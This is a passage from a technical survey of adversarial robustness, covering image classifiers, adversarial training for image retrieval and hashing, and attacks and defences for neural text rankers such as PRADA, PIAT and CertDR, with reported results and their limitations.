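Later work on other kinds of attack supports the emphasis on data quality. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against visible changes such as geometric masks, added objects and altered artistic styles. They measured the attack success rate, here the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. This rate was about 3 points lower with a tenfold increase in training data, and about 13 points lower with a tenfold increase in model size.

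The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%. It was trained on a carefully selected dataset, and models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse. Several models trained on loosely filtered web images did worse than the size of their datasets would suggest. But models trained on larger datasets were usually larger too, so the effects of dataset size and model size are hard to separate. Most of the 36 models were also not adversarially trained, so these results provide little evidence about how data affects robustness to PGD.

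### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The predicted limit near 90% may be partly due to how the test is scored. An attack can alter a small picture of a horse so much that people no longer see a horse, even when no pixel changes by more than 8/255. The test's only correct answer is still "horse".

To estimate how often this happens, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had apparently created a recognisable picture of something else.

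The three people averaged about 64% on the 2,629 attacked images, 25 points below their accuracy on the clean versions. Assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit for networks. Removing the invalid images raises this estimate to 96.5% and the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points between people and the network.

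The agreement between the two 90% figures is suggestive but could be partly coincidence. The human estimate comes from three researchers and assumes they would make no mistakes on the images they didn't see. The attack also targeted only one network. A more robust network would force the attacker to make different changes, which might produce more or fewer invalid images.

### Whether a better definition removes the conflict

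*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) argues that the standard training objective creates some of the conflict between robustness and accuracy by rewarding the same prediction even when the correct probability changes. Suppose the correct probability of "cat" is 0.9 for a blurry picture and 0.7 for a slightly altered version. The standard objective rewards a network for answering 0.9 on both, so it penalises the correct answer of 0.7 on the altered picture. A network that gave the correct probability for every picture would therefore not have the lowest possible robust error.

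Their alternative, SCORE, compares the network's output on each altered picture with the correct probability for that same altered picture. A network that knew all the correct probabilities would then have zero error, and would be as accurate and as robust as possible. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, but for suitable measures of distance the new error must satisfy

|old error − C| ≤ new error ≤ old error + C

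where C measures how much the correct probabilities vary within the ball. Lowering the old error helps at first, because it lowers the upper limit. Once the old error falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower limit, and the network becomes too uniform. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain robust overfitting.

Pang and colleagues made a small practical change, replacing the usual logarithmic measure of error with squared error. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 with a million synthetic images and reached a clean accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 86.0% for the earlier method. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was about the same, at 61.0% compared with 60.7%. They acknowledge that some trade-off remains when training data are limited.

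They also assume that an allowed change never alters which label is most likely to be correct, which lets them keep the usual test of robust accuracy. The invalid CIFAR-10 images suggest this assumption is not always true. It fails completely in the task Tsipras and colleagues constructed, where the opposite label becomes the best guess once the attacker has reversed the weak features. SCORE would treat a classifier that makes this guess as correct, even though the attacker has caused it to mislabel the original input.

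## Adversarial training for image retrieval

An image-retrieval system takes a picture as its query and ranks a collection of pictures by similarity to it. Online shops can use one to find products that look like a customer's photograph. As in dense text retrieval, a network turns each picture into a vector, and the system ranks the candidates by how close their vectors are to the query's. Researchers call training such a network metric learning, because the network learns a measure of distance. Attackers can use PGD here as they do against classifiers, but using Mądry and colleagues' training method ruined the networks, so researchers had to redesign the attack used in training.

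### Attacking an order instead of a label

A classifier labels each picture separately, but a candidate's rank in retrieval depends on the query and on every other candidate. Ranks are also whole numbers, so moving a candidate's vector slightly closer to the query usually leaves its rank unchanged. The rank's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD needs a substitute that changes gradually.

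*Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a defense against two kinds of attack. In a candidate attack, a seller alters their own product photograph to raise its rank, or a competitor's photograph to lower its rank. In a query attack, someone intercepts the customer's picture and alters it to raise or lower the rank of chosen products for that one search.

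To raise a candidate c for a set of queries Q in a collection X, the attacker looks for the change r, within the ε-ball, that makes this loss as small as possible:

loss(r) = Σ over q in Q, Σ over x in X of max(0, d(q, c + r) − d(q, x))

Here d is the distance between two pictures' vectors. A term is positive only when another picture x is closer to the query than the attacked candidate is. Suppose the candidate is at distance 0.9 from the query and three other pictures are at 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The loss is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7. If the attack brings the candidate to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.2 and the candidate moves up one place. Swapping the two distances in the formula gives the loss for lowering a candidate's rank. A query attack alters the query q instead and sums the same terms over the chosen candidates.

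Undefended networks have almost no resistance to this. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, an extended version of the 2020 paper, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked a network trained on photographs from Stanford Online Products, with ε at 8/255. For a single query, they could raise a randomly chosen candidate from around the middle of the list to the top 0.1%, or push one from the top 1% to 99.3% of the way down.

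Raising a candidate's rank for several queries at once is harder, because its vector can't be close to two queries that are far apart. On handwritten digits, with ε at 77/255, the attack brought a candidate to the top 3.3% for one query but only to the top 15.9% on average for ten queries.

Altering a query can also change its other results, which might expose the attack. An altered picture of a lamp, for example, may return shelves and toasters. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack that keeps the query's original top results near the top. This made the attack much weaker. On the digits, the attack raised a random candidate only to the top 29.2%, compared with the top 3.7% without the term.

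### Why the standard recipe makes the network collapse

Metric learning often trains on triplets, each made up of a query picture q, a positive p that should match it and a negative n that should not. The triplet loss is

L = max(0, β + d(q, p) − d(q, n))

The triplet loss is zero when the negative is farther from the query than the positive is by at least the margin β. These experiments used β = 0.2. All vectors have length one, so no distance can exceed 2.

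The method of Mądry and colleagues would alter the pictures to make this loss as large as possible, then train on the result. When Zhou and colleagues tried this in 2020, the training loss diverged. They suspected that the attacked examples were too strong, and the 2021 paper describes the failure as model collapse. A collapsed network gives all pictures nearly the same vector, so its rankings are meaningless.

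The formula suggests why training can lead to collapse. In an invented triplet, the positive is at distance 0.5 from the query and the negative is at 0.9, so the loss is zero. A strong attack might reverse the two distances and raise the loss to 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.6. If a network gives every picture the same vector, all distances are zero and the loss is exactly 0.2 whatever the attacker does. Collapsing therefore lowers the loss on every triplet whose negative the attack has brought closer than the positive. Mądry and colleagues' smallest digit classifiers had collapsed in a similar way, giving the same answer for every image.

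Metric learning also lacks the fixed targets that labels give a classifier, as Ke (2025) points out in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*. The nearest equivalent is the centre of a class's vectors, which keeps moving until training ends. Ke argues that this movement can keep adversarial training from converging.

### Training on pictures with shifted vectors

The 2020 paper's fix, later named the embedding-shifted triplet, uses the observation that every ranking attack has to move some picture's vector a considerable distance. During training, PGD alters each of the triplet's three pictures to move its vector as far as possible from its original position, in any direction. The network then trains on the altered triplet with the usual loss. Training converged without collapse and gave moderate robustness.

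Moving the vectors in arbitrary directions wastes much of the training. A negative may land on the far side of the query, where the gradient pushes it towards the wrong group of pictures. A difficult triplet may become easy, and then its loss is zero and the network learns nothing from it.

Leaving the query unaltered partly fixes this, because the gradients then have one reliable reference point. That change alone raised robustness by 49% to 402%, depending on the dataset, on a score explained below.

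### Pulling the positive and the negative together

Zhou and colleagues then proposed the anti-collapse triplet, which also leaves the query alone. PGD alters the positive and the negative to bring their vectors as close together as possible:

minimise ‖f(p + r₁) − f(n + r₂)‖

Here f is the network, and r₁ and r₂ are the changes to the two pictures. Training on the triplet loss then teaches the network to separate them again. For the invented triplet, the distances might develop like this:

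| | Query to positive | Query to negative | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Attacked, before training | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Attacked again, after training | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0 |

In ordinary training, this triplet would not have changed the model, because its loss was already zero. The attack makes the triplet useful for training by moving both pictures to the same point. After enough training, a new attack of the same size moves them only a little, and the positive still ranks first by more than the margin.

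The attack is complete once the two vectors coincide, at which point the loss is 0.2. The loss would also be 0.2 if the network gave every picture the same vector, so collapsing in this way would not lower it.

#### Results on five datasets

Zhou and colleagues tested both defences on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), birds (CUB), cars (CARS) and products (Stanford Online Products, or SOP). For birds and cars, the test images came from classes not used in training. They measured ordinary retrieval with recall at 1 (R@1), the percentage of queries whose top result belongs to the right class.

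They measured robustness with a new metric, the empirical robustness score (ERS). It covers nine white-box attacks, including the four that raise or lower candidates. Others move a query's vector as far as possible, towards a random target, or towards the nearest wrong result. They convert each result to a score from 0 to 100, scoring one attack in two ways, and ERS is the average of the ten scores. For example, if an attack tries to raise a candidate from the middle of the list to the top but only gets it to 24.1% of the way down, the network scores 48.2.

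| Dataset | R@1, no defence | R@1, embedding-shifted | R@1, anti-collapse | ERS, no defence | ERS, embedding-shifted | ERS, anti-collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 13.3 | 40.5 | 78.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.6 | 78.6 | 79.4 | 4.5 | 36.4 | 67.7 |
| CUB | 53.9 | 8.5 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 33.9 |
| CARS | 62.5 | 30.7 | 43.4 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 38.6 |
| SOP | 62.9 | 46.0 | 47.5 | 4.0 | 31.7 | 50.8 |

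The anti-collapse triplet beat the older defence on both measures in every test. Zhou and colleagues report robustness improvements ranging from 60% on SOP, where ERS rose from 31.7 to 50.8, to 540% on CUB. The older defence had barely worked on CUB, so even a modest score there is a large percentage gain.

The older defence also did badly on CUB partly because of its settings. Zhou and Patel (2022) later tested it with 8 attack steps instead of 32 in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, and it reached an R@1 of 37.1 and an ERS of 7.9. The anti-collapse triplet with 8 steps had a lower R@1 of 30.6, but its ERS of 31.3 was about four times as high.

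Much of the improvement comes from leaving the query unaltered. With that one change, the embedding-shifted defence reached an ERS of 47.2 on SOP, 3.6 points below the anti-collapse triplet. The gap was wider on cars, where it scored 26.1 against the triplet's 38.6.

All of these networks remain vulnerable to attack. On birds, anti-collapse training halved R@1 on unperturbed images to 27.5, and an attack that moved the query's vector as far as it could reduced it further to 11.1. As with classifiers, training with a weaker attack produced less robust networks. Replacing PGD with FGSM in anti-collapse training lowered ERS from 33.9 to 18.9 on birds and from 78.6 to 31.5 on digits.

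### Choosing how hard the attacked triplets should be

Merging two vectors is an indirect way to raise the triplet loss, and it takes many steps. Zhou and Patel instead raise the loss directly but stop partway. They define a triplet's hardness as

H = d(q, p) − d(q, n)

which is negative when the positive is closer. The attack increases H until it reaches a chosen target. A target of 2, the highest possible value, reproduces Mądry and colleagues' method, while a target equal to the triplet's starting hardness leaves it unaltered, as in ordinary training.

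The target hardness needs careful choice. On the bird dataset, a target of −0.1 gave an R@1 of 36.8 and an ERS of 33.8, while a target of 0 made the network collapse, with an R@1 of 0.8. At a hardness of 0 the triplet loss equals the margin, so collapsing doesn't increase the loss. The anti-collapse attack has the same upper limit on hardness but probably reaches that limit less often, because bringing two vectors to the same point is harder than making two distances equal.

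The collapsed network still had an ERS of 29.7, only about four points below the working one. It gives every picture the same vector, so an attack can't move its vectors, and this raises its ERS. ERS is therefore of little use without R@1.

Zhou and Patel also let the target rise during training, from −0.2 when the loss is high towards 0 as the loss falls. On birds, this gave slightly better ordinary retrieval and slightly less robustness than the fixed target of −0.1. Their full method adds a loss term that keeps the unaltered query closer to its attacked version than to its positive. They acknowledge that the full method's good R@1 comes largely from how they picked the original triplets. With the same selection, the anti-collapse triplet's R@1 on birds rose to 39.4, but its ERS was only 24.2.

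Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, argue that altering all three pictures at once weakens the attack. The attack reaches its target by moving each picture a little, so the network never trains against large movements. They alter only the query in one batch, and only the positives and negatives in the next. To prevent collapse, they track a version of hardness that gives more weight to the pictures nearest the query, and limit the attack as this measure approaches zero. Their method uses 16 attack steps, half as many as the versions of the other methods shown here:

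| Training method | CUB: R@1 / ERS | CARS: R@1 / ERS | SOP: R@1 / ERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-collapse triplet | 27.5 / 33.9 | 43.4 / 38.6 | 47.5 / 50.8 |
| Zhou and Patel | 34.9 / 36.0 | 60.2 / 46.0 | 46.8 / 61.6 |
| Tian and colleagues | 34.9 / 38.6 | 60.7 / 47.7 | 48.3 / 62.4 |

On cars, the two newer methods do almost as well at ordinary retrieval as an undefended network. On birds and products, their R@1 is still about 15 to 19 points lower.

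Tian and colleagues also criticise ERS for ignoring a candidate's position before the attack. Their replacement score measures the share of the intended change that the attack fails to make. If an attack tries to move a candidate from 50% to 0% but only gets it to 20%, the score is 40%. Their method also leads on this score, with 51.6% on birds compared with 47.2% for Zhou and Patel's.

The new score leaves out the attack that moves a query towards a random target. Tian and colleagues object that this attack uses cosine similarity while the networks learn with ordinary distance, but the difference matters little when all vectors have length one, because the two measures then rank results identically. On bird pictures, the omitted attack brought queries to an average cosine of 0.97 with their targets in Tian and colleagues' network, although an attack trying to move vectors as far as possible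 shifted them by only 0.16 on average. Both figures make sense only if unrelated pictures already had similar vectors. Part of the method's resistance therefore probably comes from keeping the vectors close together, though not so close that retrieval fails.

Most of this work assumes that the collection is fixed and that the attacker alters only one of the two pictures being compared. Ke studies clustering, where a program groups unlabelled pictures by the distances between them and an attacker may have altered both pictures in a pair. His defence trains several networks on overlapping parts of the data, so that one altered picture is less likely to fool all of them.

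### Training for binary codes

Some systems save memory and time by storing each picture as a short binary code instead of a list of decimals. A hashing network outputs a code whose values are each −1 or 1, and the system ranks pictures by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two codes differ. The codes (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1) are at distance 2.

An attacker tries to make such a network flip as many positions in a picture's code as possible, or produce the code of a chosen target. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023) describes the first effective adversarial training for hashing, which used targeted attacks and trained the network to move the attacked picture's code back towards the original's.

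The missing label is also a problem in adversarial training for image retrieval. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) replaces the label with a "mainstay code", a binary code that represents a picture's meaning. The min-max objective then works much as it does for classifiers. The training also aims to preserve retrieval on unaltered pictures.

### Starting from a strong pretrained network

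The triplet defences mostly used small networks. Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards specific applications and larger pretrained models. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) applies adversarial training to recognising the same person in images from different cameras, and notes that most defences for classifiers do not carry over to retrieval.

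*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests robust versions of CLIP, a widely used network trained on pictures and captions. The attacker alters the query picture and does not need access to the collection being searched. In the paper's examples, with ε at 4/255, a robust CLIP network still returned pictures with related content, while two other similarity models did not.

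The most detailed recent results concern place recognition, in which a robot or vehicle works out where it is by retrieving geotagged photographs that resemble its camera image. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked two leading models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*. With ε at 1/255, R@1 fell to 0.2% or less on four benchmarks.

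Their defence continues the training of a released model with three loss terms:

- The model's original loss on unaltered pictures.
- A ranking loss on the attacked query, which has to rank even its most distant correct match above the nearest wrong ones. One correct match in first place would be enough for a right answer, but demanding more keeps every query useful for training.
- An anchor, equal to the squared distance between the attacked query's vector and the vector that the original, frozen model gave the unaltered query.

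The anchor gives metric learning a fixed target, which it otherwise lacks. It also discourages collapse, because the original model's vectors are well spread out. As a further precaution, the attack starts at a tenth of its full size and grows over five passes through the data. Training stops if the nearest neighbours of a fixed set of pictures change too much.

Kira and colleagues decided in advance to lose at most 5 points of ordinary R@1 on their validation queries. Within that limit, their method raised R@1 under attack from zero to 47.3 for SuperVLAD and 55.3 for BoQ. Training with the same attack but a simpler ranking loss and no anchor produced no usable model within the limit. It could make the models more robust, but only by losing about three times as much ordinary accuracy.

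Against attacks of size 2/255 on the test sets, the anchored models were as robust as the most robust models trained without the anchor, and about ten points better on unaltered queries. At 4/255, they were 6 to 9 points less robust, with the same advantage on unaltered queries. The robustness held up against stronger versions of the attack, with no sign of gradient masking.

The 5-point limit did not hold on two difficult benchmarks that differ strongly from the training data, where ordinary R@1 fell by up to 24 points. The defence also covers only altered queries, because Kira and colleagues assume that nobody can change the stored photographs. That assumption is reasonable for a robot's map, but a shop where sellers upload the pictures would still need a separate defence against candidate attacks.

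## Training text rankers against altered words

PGD can brighten a pixel slightly and still produce a valid picture, but it can't make a similarly small change to a word. A text network first looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table that gives it a vector. An attack can compute the gradient for that vector and take a step, but the result will almost never match another entry in the table. Suppose, with two-number vectors, that "cheap" is at (1.0, 0.2) and "inexpensive" is at (0.7, 0.5). An FGSM step of 0.1 might move "cheap" to (1.1, 0.3), which matches no word's vector, so no attacker could type it.

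Researchers train text rankers against altered words in two ways. Some alter the word vectors, even though the results may not match any real words. This is fast because the gradient gives the direction of the change, and a single step needs only one extra pass through the network. Others substitute real words, which gives the model the kind of text an attacker would submit but requires a slow search for every document.

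### Perturbing the word vectors

FGSM works on word vectors as it does on pixels, moving every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With a retriever's contrastive loss, this lowers the relevant passage's score or raises the scores of irrelevant ones. Training on the shifted vectors then teaches the model to rank the passages correctly despite the change.

*Adversarial Sampling and Training for Semi-Supervised Information Retrieval* (2018) applied Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about nearly linear networks to document search. FreeLB, a 2019 method by Zhu and colleagues, trained models for general language tasks by perturbing word vectors with several gradient steps.

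Lupart and Clinchant (2023) tried the one-step version, FGSM training, on both main families of BERT-based retrievers, dense and sparse. Sparse retrievers give each text a weight for every word in a vocabulary, most of them zero, and match texts on the words they share. They trained both kinds with and without distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the scores of a stronger one. FGSM training improved retrieval on data similar to the training data, on other collections, and on queries with typing errors.

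These gains are on ordinary and misspelt queries, not on documents that someone has rewritten to rank higher. They are little evidence of resistance to an attacker, since FGSM training can leave an image classifier with no resistance to PGD. Here FGSM seems to serve more to help the model generalise than to defend it.

The training improved results on misspelt queries even though a typing error is not a small change to a vector. BERT usually splits a misspelt word into several unfamiliar pieces, which have different vectors and may outnumber the original pieces. The training must therefore have helped with changes outside the ball, probably by making the scores less sensitive in general.

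Typing errors have more direct remedies. Liu and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of their survey, describe one that adds misspelt queries to the training data with the same correct answers as the originals. Another, called self-teaching, trains the model to treat a misspelt query like the correctly spelt one.

### Whether the ball contains an attacker's changes

A ball around a word's vector is a poor match for the changes people can make to a text. In the example above, the ball around "cheap" includes "inexpensive" only if ε is at least 0.3. If "loud" is at (1.2, 0.4), a ball that size includes it too. A small ball usually contains no other word, and a ball large enough to contain a word's synonyms may also contain words with quite different meanings.

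The ball also allows small changes to every word at once, while an attacker replaces a few words completely. It doesn't cover insertions, because an extra word adds a vector instead of moving an existing one. A fixed ε can also become relatively smaller during training, because the network can enlarge all its word vectors. Images don't have this problem because the brightness range of a pixel never changes.

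An attack on rerankers provides some evidence that useful substitutes lie far from the original word. In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used PGD to move the vectors of selected words, then looked for real synonyms in the direction of the movement. They removed the step that returns a vector to the ball because it limited the movement and gave poor results.

Training on vectors may still help, because a model whose scores change little when a word's vector shifts slightly may also treat nearby synonyms alike. But resisting vector perturbations does not show that a model resists real rewording, so a defender needs to test it against altered text.

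### The word substitution ranking attack

Wu and colleagues defined the task that most of this work has since used, the word substitution ranking attack. The attacker has a document and a target query, and tries to raise the document's position by replacing some of its words with synonyms. For a document d of M words, the perturbation set is

S(d) = all d′ that differ from d in at most ε · M words, each replaced by one of its synonyms

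The fraction ε limits how many words change, and the synonym list limits what each can become. The set of possible texts is finite but far too large to search completely. If 20 words have ten synonyms each, there are 11²⁰ versions of the text, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

Their attack, PRADA, assumes that the attacker sees only the order of the results:

1. Send the search system many queries and record its ranked lists. Train a substitute BERT model to score the top result of each list above the others.
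2. Use the substitute's gradient to find the words in the document that most affect its position, up to 50 word pieces in a long document or 20 in a short passage.
3. Move the vectors of those words with three PGD steps, in the direction that raises the document above the others in the list.
4. Take the words one at a time. For each, find the synonym whose vector points most nearly the same way as the moved vector, substitute it, and query the real system again. Keep the new word only if the document has risen.

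Wu and colleagues used their attack, PRADA, against a BERT reranker on 200 queries from each of two MS MARCO collections, one of web documents averaging 1,129 words and one of passages averaging 58. For each query they picked nine targets, one from every ten positions between 11 and 100. PRADA moved 96.7% of the targeted documents up the ranking by changing 4.0% of their words, and 91.4% of the targeted passages by changing 7.8%.

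Any rise in a document's rank counts as a success here, which is a lenient standard. Replacing the first 50 words of a long document with random words raised its rank 65.9% of the time, compared with only 10.7% for the last 50 words.

Term spamming, here by repeating the query's words, had a higher success rate than PRADA on passages, at 99.5%, but was much easier to notice. Three people judged a mixture of original and altered documents, and they took 88% of the originals, 85% of PRADA's versions and only 6% of the spammed versions to be unaltered. A spam detector at its strictest setting caught 99.4% of the spammed documents and 19.2% of PRADA's. PRADA did not preserve the meaning perfectly, and the judges gave its documents an average of 1.37 out of 2 for agreement with the originals.

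Tests with parts of the attack removed show how much the gradient contributes. All of these figures are success rates on passages:

| | PGD moves the vectors | Random movement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose synonyms and keep those that help | 91.4% | 90.2% |
| Use the word nearest the moved vector, without checking | 47.8% | 10.6% |

PGD's direction matters a great deal when PRADA skips the check against the real system, but a random direction does almost as well when the check is included. Most of PRADA's strength therefore comes from trying real words and watching the rank, so a defence that only made the gradient less useful would do little to stop this attack.

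### Keeping the order unchanged

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, designed a training method, PIAT, against word substitution. They started by dividing the error into two parts, as TRADES does for classifiers:

robust ranking error = natural ranking error + boundary ranking error

The natural ranking error is the share of documents that the model ranks in the wrong position when no words are altered. The boundary ranking error is the share that it ranks correctly but that some allowed substitution can move past a neighbouring position. For instance, a document correctly ranked fifth counts towards the boundary error if replacing a few words with synonyms can lift it to fourth or higher.

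Computing this requires the correct position of every document, which search collections do not provide. In the MS MARCO passage collection, most queries have only one passage marked as relevant, and nothing gives the proper order of the other 99 candidates. Liu and colleagues therefore used an upper bound:

boundary ranking error ≤ share of documents whose position some allowed substitution can change

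The right-hand side counts every document that a substitution can move, whether or not it was correctly placed, so it includes every correctly placed document that crosses the boundary. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct positions. If no substitution changes any position, the model has "perturbation invariance" and its boundary error is zero.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the bound exceeds the true boundary error by no more than the natural ranking error. That is a weak guarantee, because the natural error counts every document that is not in its exact position. If a model moves the last of four documents to the top and keeps the others in order, all four are in the wrong place and the natural error is 100%. The bound is more useful for guiding training than for estimating the error.

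#### The combined loss

The number of changed positions has no useful gradient, so PIAT replaces both errors with smooth losses:

L = λ · L_nat + (1 − λ) · L_adv

L_nat is the ordinary contrastive loss on labelled passages. L_adv compares the model's ranking of the original candidates with its ranking after an attack has altered some of them. Because L_adv uses the model's own ranking as the reference, the model can learn from unlabelled passages. The weight λ balances the two losses, and the main experiments used 0.5.

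Liu and colleagues tried three versions of L_adv:

- The KL version turns the scores of all the candidates into probabilities that add up to 1, before and after the attack. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.
- The ListNet version gives a probability to every possible order of the candidates, where orders that agree with the scores are more likely. It compares those probabilities before and after the attack.
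- The ListMLE version considers only the original order, and computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores after the attack give to it. This is cheaper, since even ten passages have 3.6 million possible orders.

In an invented example, three passages score 3, 2 and 0, and an attack raises the last score to 2.5, moving that passage into second place. The KL loss rises from 0 to 0.24. The ListMLE loss rises from 0.48 to 1.65, about five times as large an increase, because the original order has become much less likely. Liu and colleagues expected the KL version to be too mild when one passage jumps from the bottom to the top and the others each move down only one place.

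#### Training and test results

The experiments used the MS MARCO passage collection, and BM25 supplied 100 candidate passages per query. To save time, Liu and colleagues generated attacks for only 100,000 training queries, a tenth of the total. For each query, they took ten candidates that were not the labelled answer and used the word substitution attack to change at most 20 words in each.

They describe generating the altered passages first, then using them in the loss. If the passages stayed fixed during training, the method differed from that of Mądry and colleagues, which attacks the current weights at every update. Wu and colleagues had considered generating new attacks at every step for a text ranker but rejected this as far too slow.

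The test covered 1,000 other queries, with nine altered passages in each list of candidates. For a BERT reranker the results were:

| Training | Clean MRR@10 | MRR@10 under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1% |
| PIAT, KL | 0.3860 | 0.3686 | 41.2% |
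| PIAT, ListNet | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1% |
| PIAT, ListMLE | 0.3910 | 0.3705 | 38.3% |

Plain adversarial training adds the attacked passages to the ordinary training data. It lowered the attack success rate by 37 points, but training on randomly chosen synonyms lowered it by 29 points without running any attack, so searching for harmful synonyms contributed about 8 points. Using a loss that trains the model to preserve its original ranking lowered the rate by another 19 points. In this experiment, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of training examples.

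Plain adversarial training also made ordinary retrieval slightly worse, as it usually does for image classifiers, while PIAT made it slightly better. Liu and colleagues credit the unlabelled passages for the improvement, but only the ListMLE version's clean MRR@10 was significantly higher than the best competing method's. The balance between retrieval and robustness depends on λ. Too much weight on the ordinary loss reduced robustness considerably and hardly improved retrieval, while too little made retrieval noticeably worse for a small gain in robustness.

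The attack harmed searchers less than its success rate suggests. It raised the rank of 92.1% of its target passages in the undefended model, but MRR@10 fell by only 16%, because a passage that climbs from 85th place to 60th does not affect the top ten. With the ListNet version, MRR@10 fell by 4%. Altered passages also moved less far, and a measure of position shifts across the whole list dropped from 32.3 to 7.2.

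Results on other models were similar. For PROP, a model pretrained specifically for ranking, the ListNet version reduced the attack's success rate from 90.3% to 35.0%. For ConvKNRM, an older and weaker neural ranker, the rate fell from 95.1% to 48.3%. The attack had a 56.4% success rate against BM25 without any defence, but it reused passages optimised against BERT, so an attack designed for BM25 might do better.

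The main weakness of these results is that training and testing used the same attack. The model learned from up to a million passages altered by this attack, and the test passages were altered under the same limit on substitutions. Even on this easy test, PIAT left more than a third of the attacked passages ranked higher than before the attack. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only word substitution, and leave other and unseen attacks to future work. An adaptive attacker could begin by trying every synonym for each word instead of just one.

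### Certifying the top results

A certificate covers every attack within the perturbation set, rather than depending on one attack. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CertDR, the first method for certifying text rankers. It aims to prove that no document ranked below position K can enter the top K, even if the attacker replaces every word in it with a synonym.

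There are too many possible rewordings to check them all, so CertDR changes the ranker. It gives each word a set of close synonyms, makes many copies of the document by drawing each word at random from its set, and averages the model's scores over the copies. Replacing a word with a synonym changes this average only slightly, because the two words share most of their close synonyms and so the random copies are similar.

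Let o_w be the smallest share of its set that a word w has in common with any of its synonyms. With scores between 0 and 1, no allowed rewording can raise a document's average score by more than

o_d = 1 − (the product of o_w over the words the attacker may change)

An attacker can raise document d's score by at most o_d, so the top K results are safe if the document in position K outscores the next one by more than the largest o_d among the documents below it. If every word's set overlaps by at least 99% with the sets of its synonyms, an attacker who may change 10 words can raise the score by at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.10. For an average MS MARCO passage of 58 words, all replaceable, the limit is 0.44, and few neighbouring results have scores that far apart. Wu and colleagues proved that no tighter limit is possible without knowing more about the ranker.

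The proof therefore covers few queries. With BERT ranking passages, CertDR certified the top five results for 15.0% of queries and the top ten for 9.5%. On long documents, it certified the top ten for 3.0% of queries.

Averaging also makes the ranking worse. On long documents, MRR@10 fell from 0.4428 to 0.2259 when CertDR used a normally trained model. Training the model on randomly reworded documents raised the score to 0.3635. The method is also slow. Estimating the average takes 1,000 random copies of each document, so scoring 100 candidates for one query would take 100,000 runs of the reranker.

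#### Why its success rate is not comparable

When Wu and colleagues attacked passages with PRADA, the success rate was 91.4% without a defence, 64.6% after training on random synonyms and 57.4% with CertDR. Liu and colleagues later reported 56.9% for CertDR and 55.1% for plain adversarial training. The CertDR figures are not directly comparable with the others because they are conditional success rates, which count only the queries whose lists CertDR had certified.

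Those queries are probably easier to defend, because certification requires a wide gap between two neighbouring results. They are also few, making up only 30 of the 200 test queries (15.0%) on passages. On long documents, the conditional rate was 40.0%, compared with 96.7% for the undefended model, but it is based on only six of the 200 queries (3.0%).

An attack can still succeed on a certified list, because the certificate only guarantees that lower-ranked documents stay out of the top K. Moving a passage from 80th place to 60th counts as a successful attack and doesn't contradict the proof.

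MRR can be compared directly between models. In Liu and colleagues' test, CertDR's MRR@10 fell only slightly, from 0.3202 on clean lists to 0.3026 under attack. But the undefended BERT model scored 0.3225 under the same attack, so searchers would have been better off without the defence.

### Changes that are not synonyms

All of these defences assume that the attacker only replaces words with synonyms. In *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) moved documents far up or down the rankings by adding a few words. They found a small set of words that worked across many documents. The rankers also depended heavily on the beginning of a document, which fits PRADA's finding that random words had much more effect at the start of a long document than at the end.

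*One Word is Enough* (2026) describes attacks that insert or substitute a single word related to the query. They succeeded up to 91% of the time against rerankers based on BERT and on monoT5, a ranker built from a text-generating model. PIAT's training did not include insertions, and the substituted word need not be a synonym of the original. A model could therefore pass the PIAT test and still be vulnerable to this attack.

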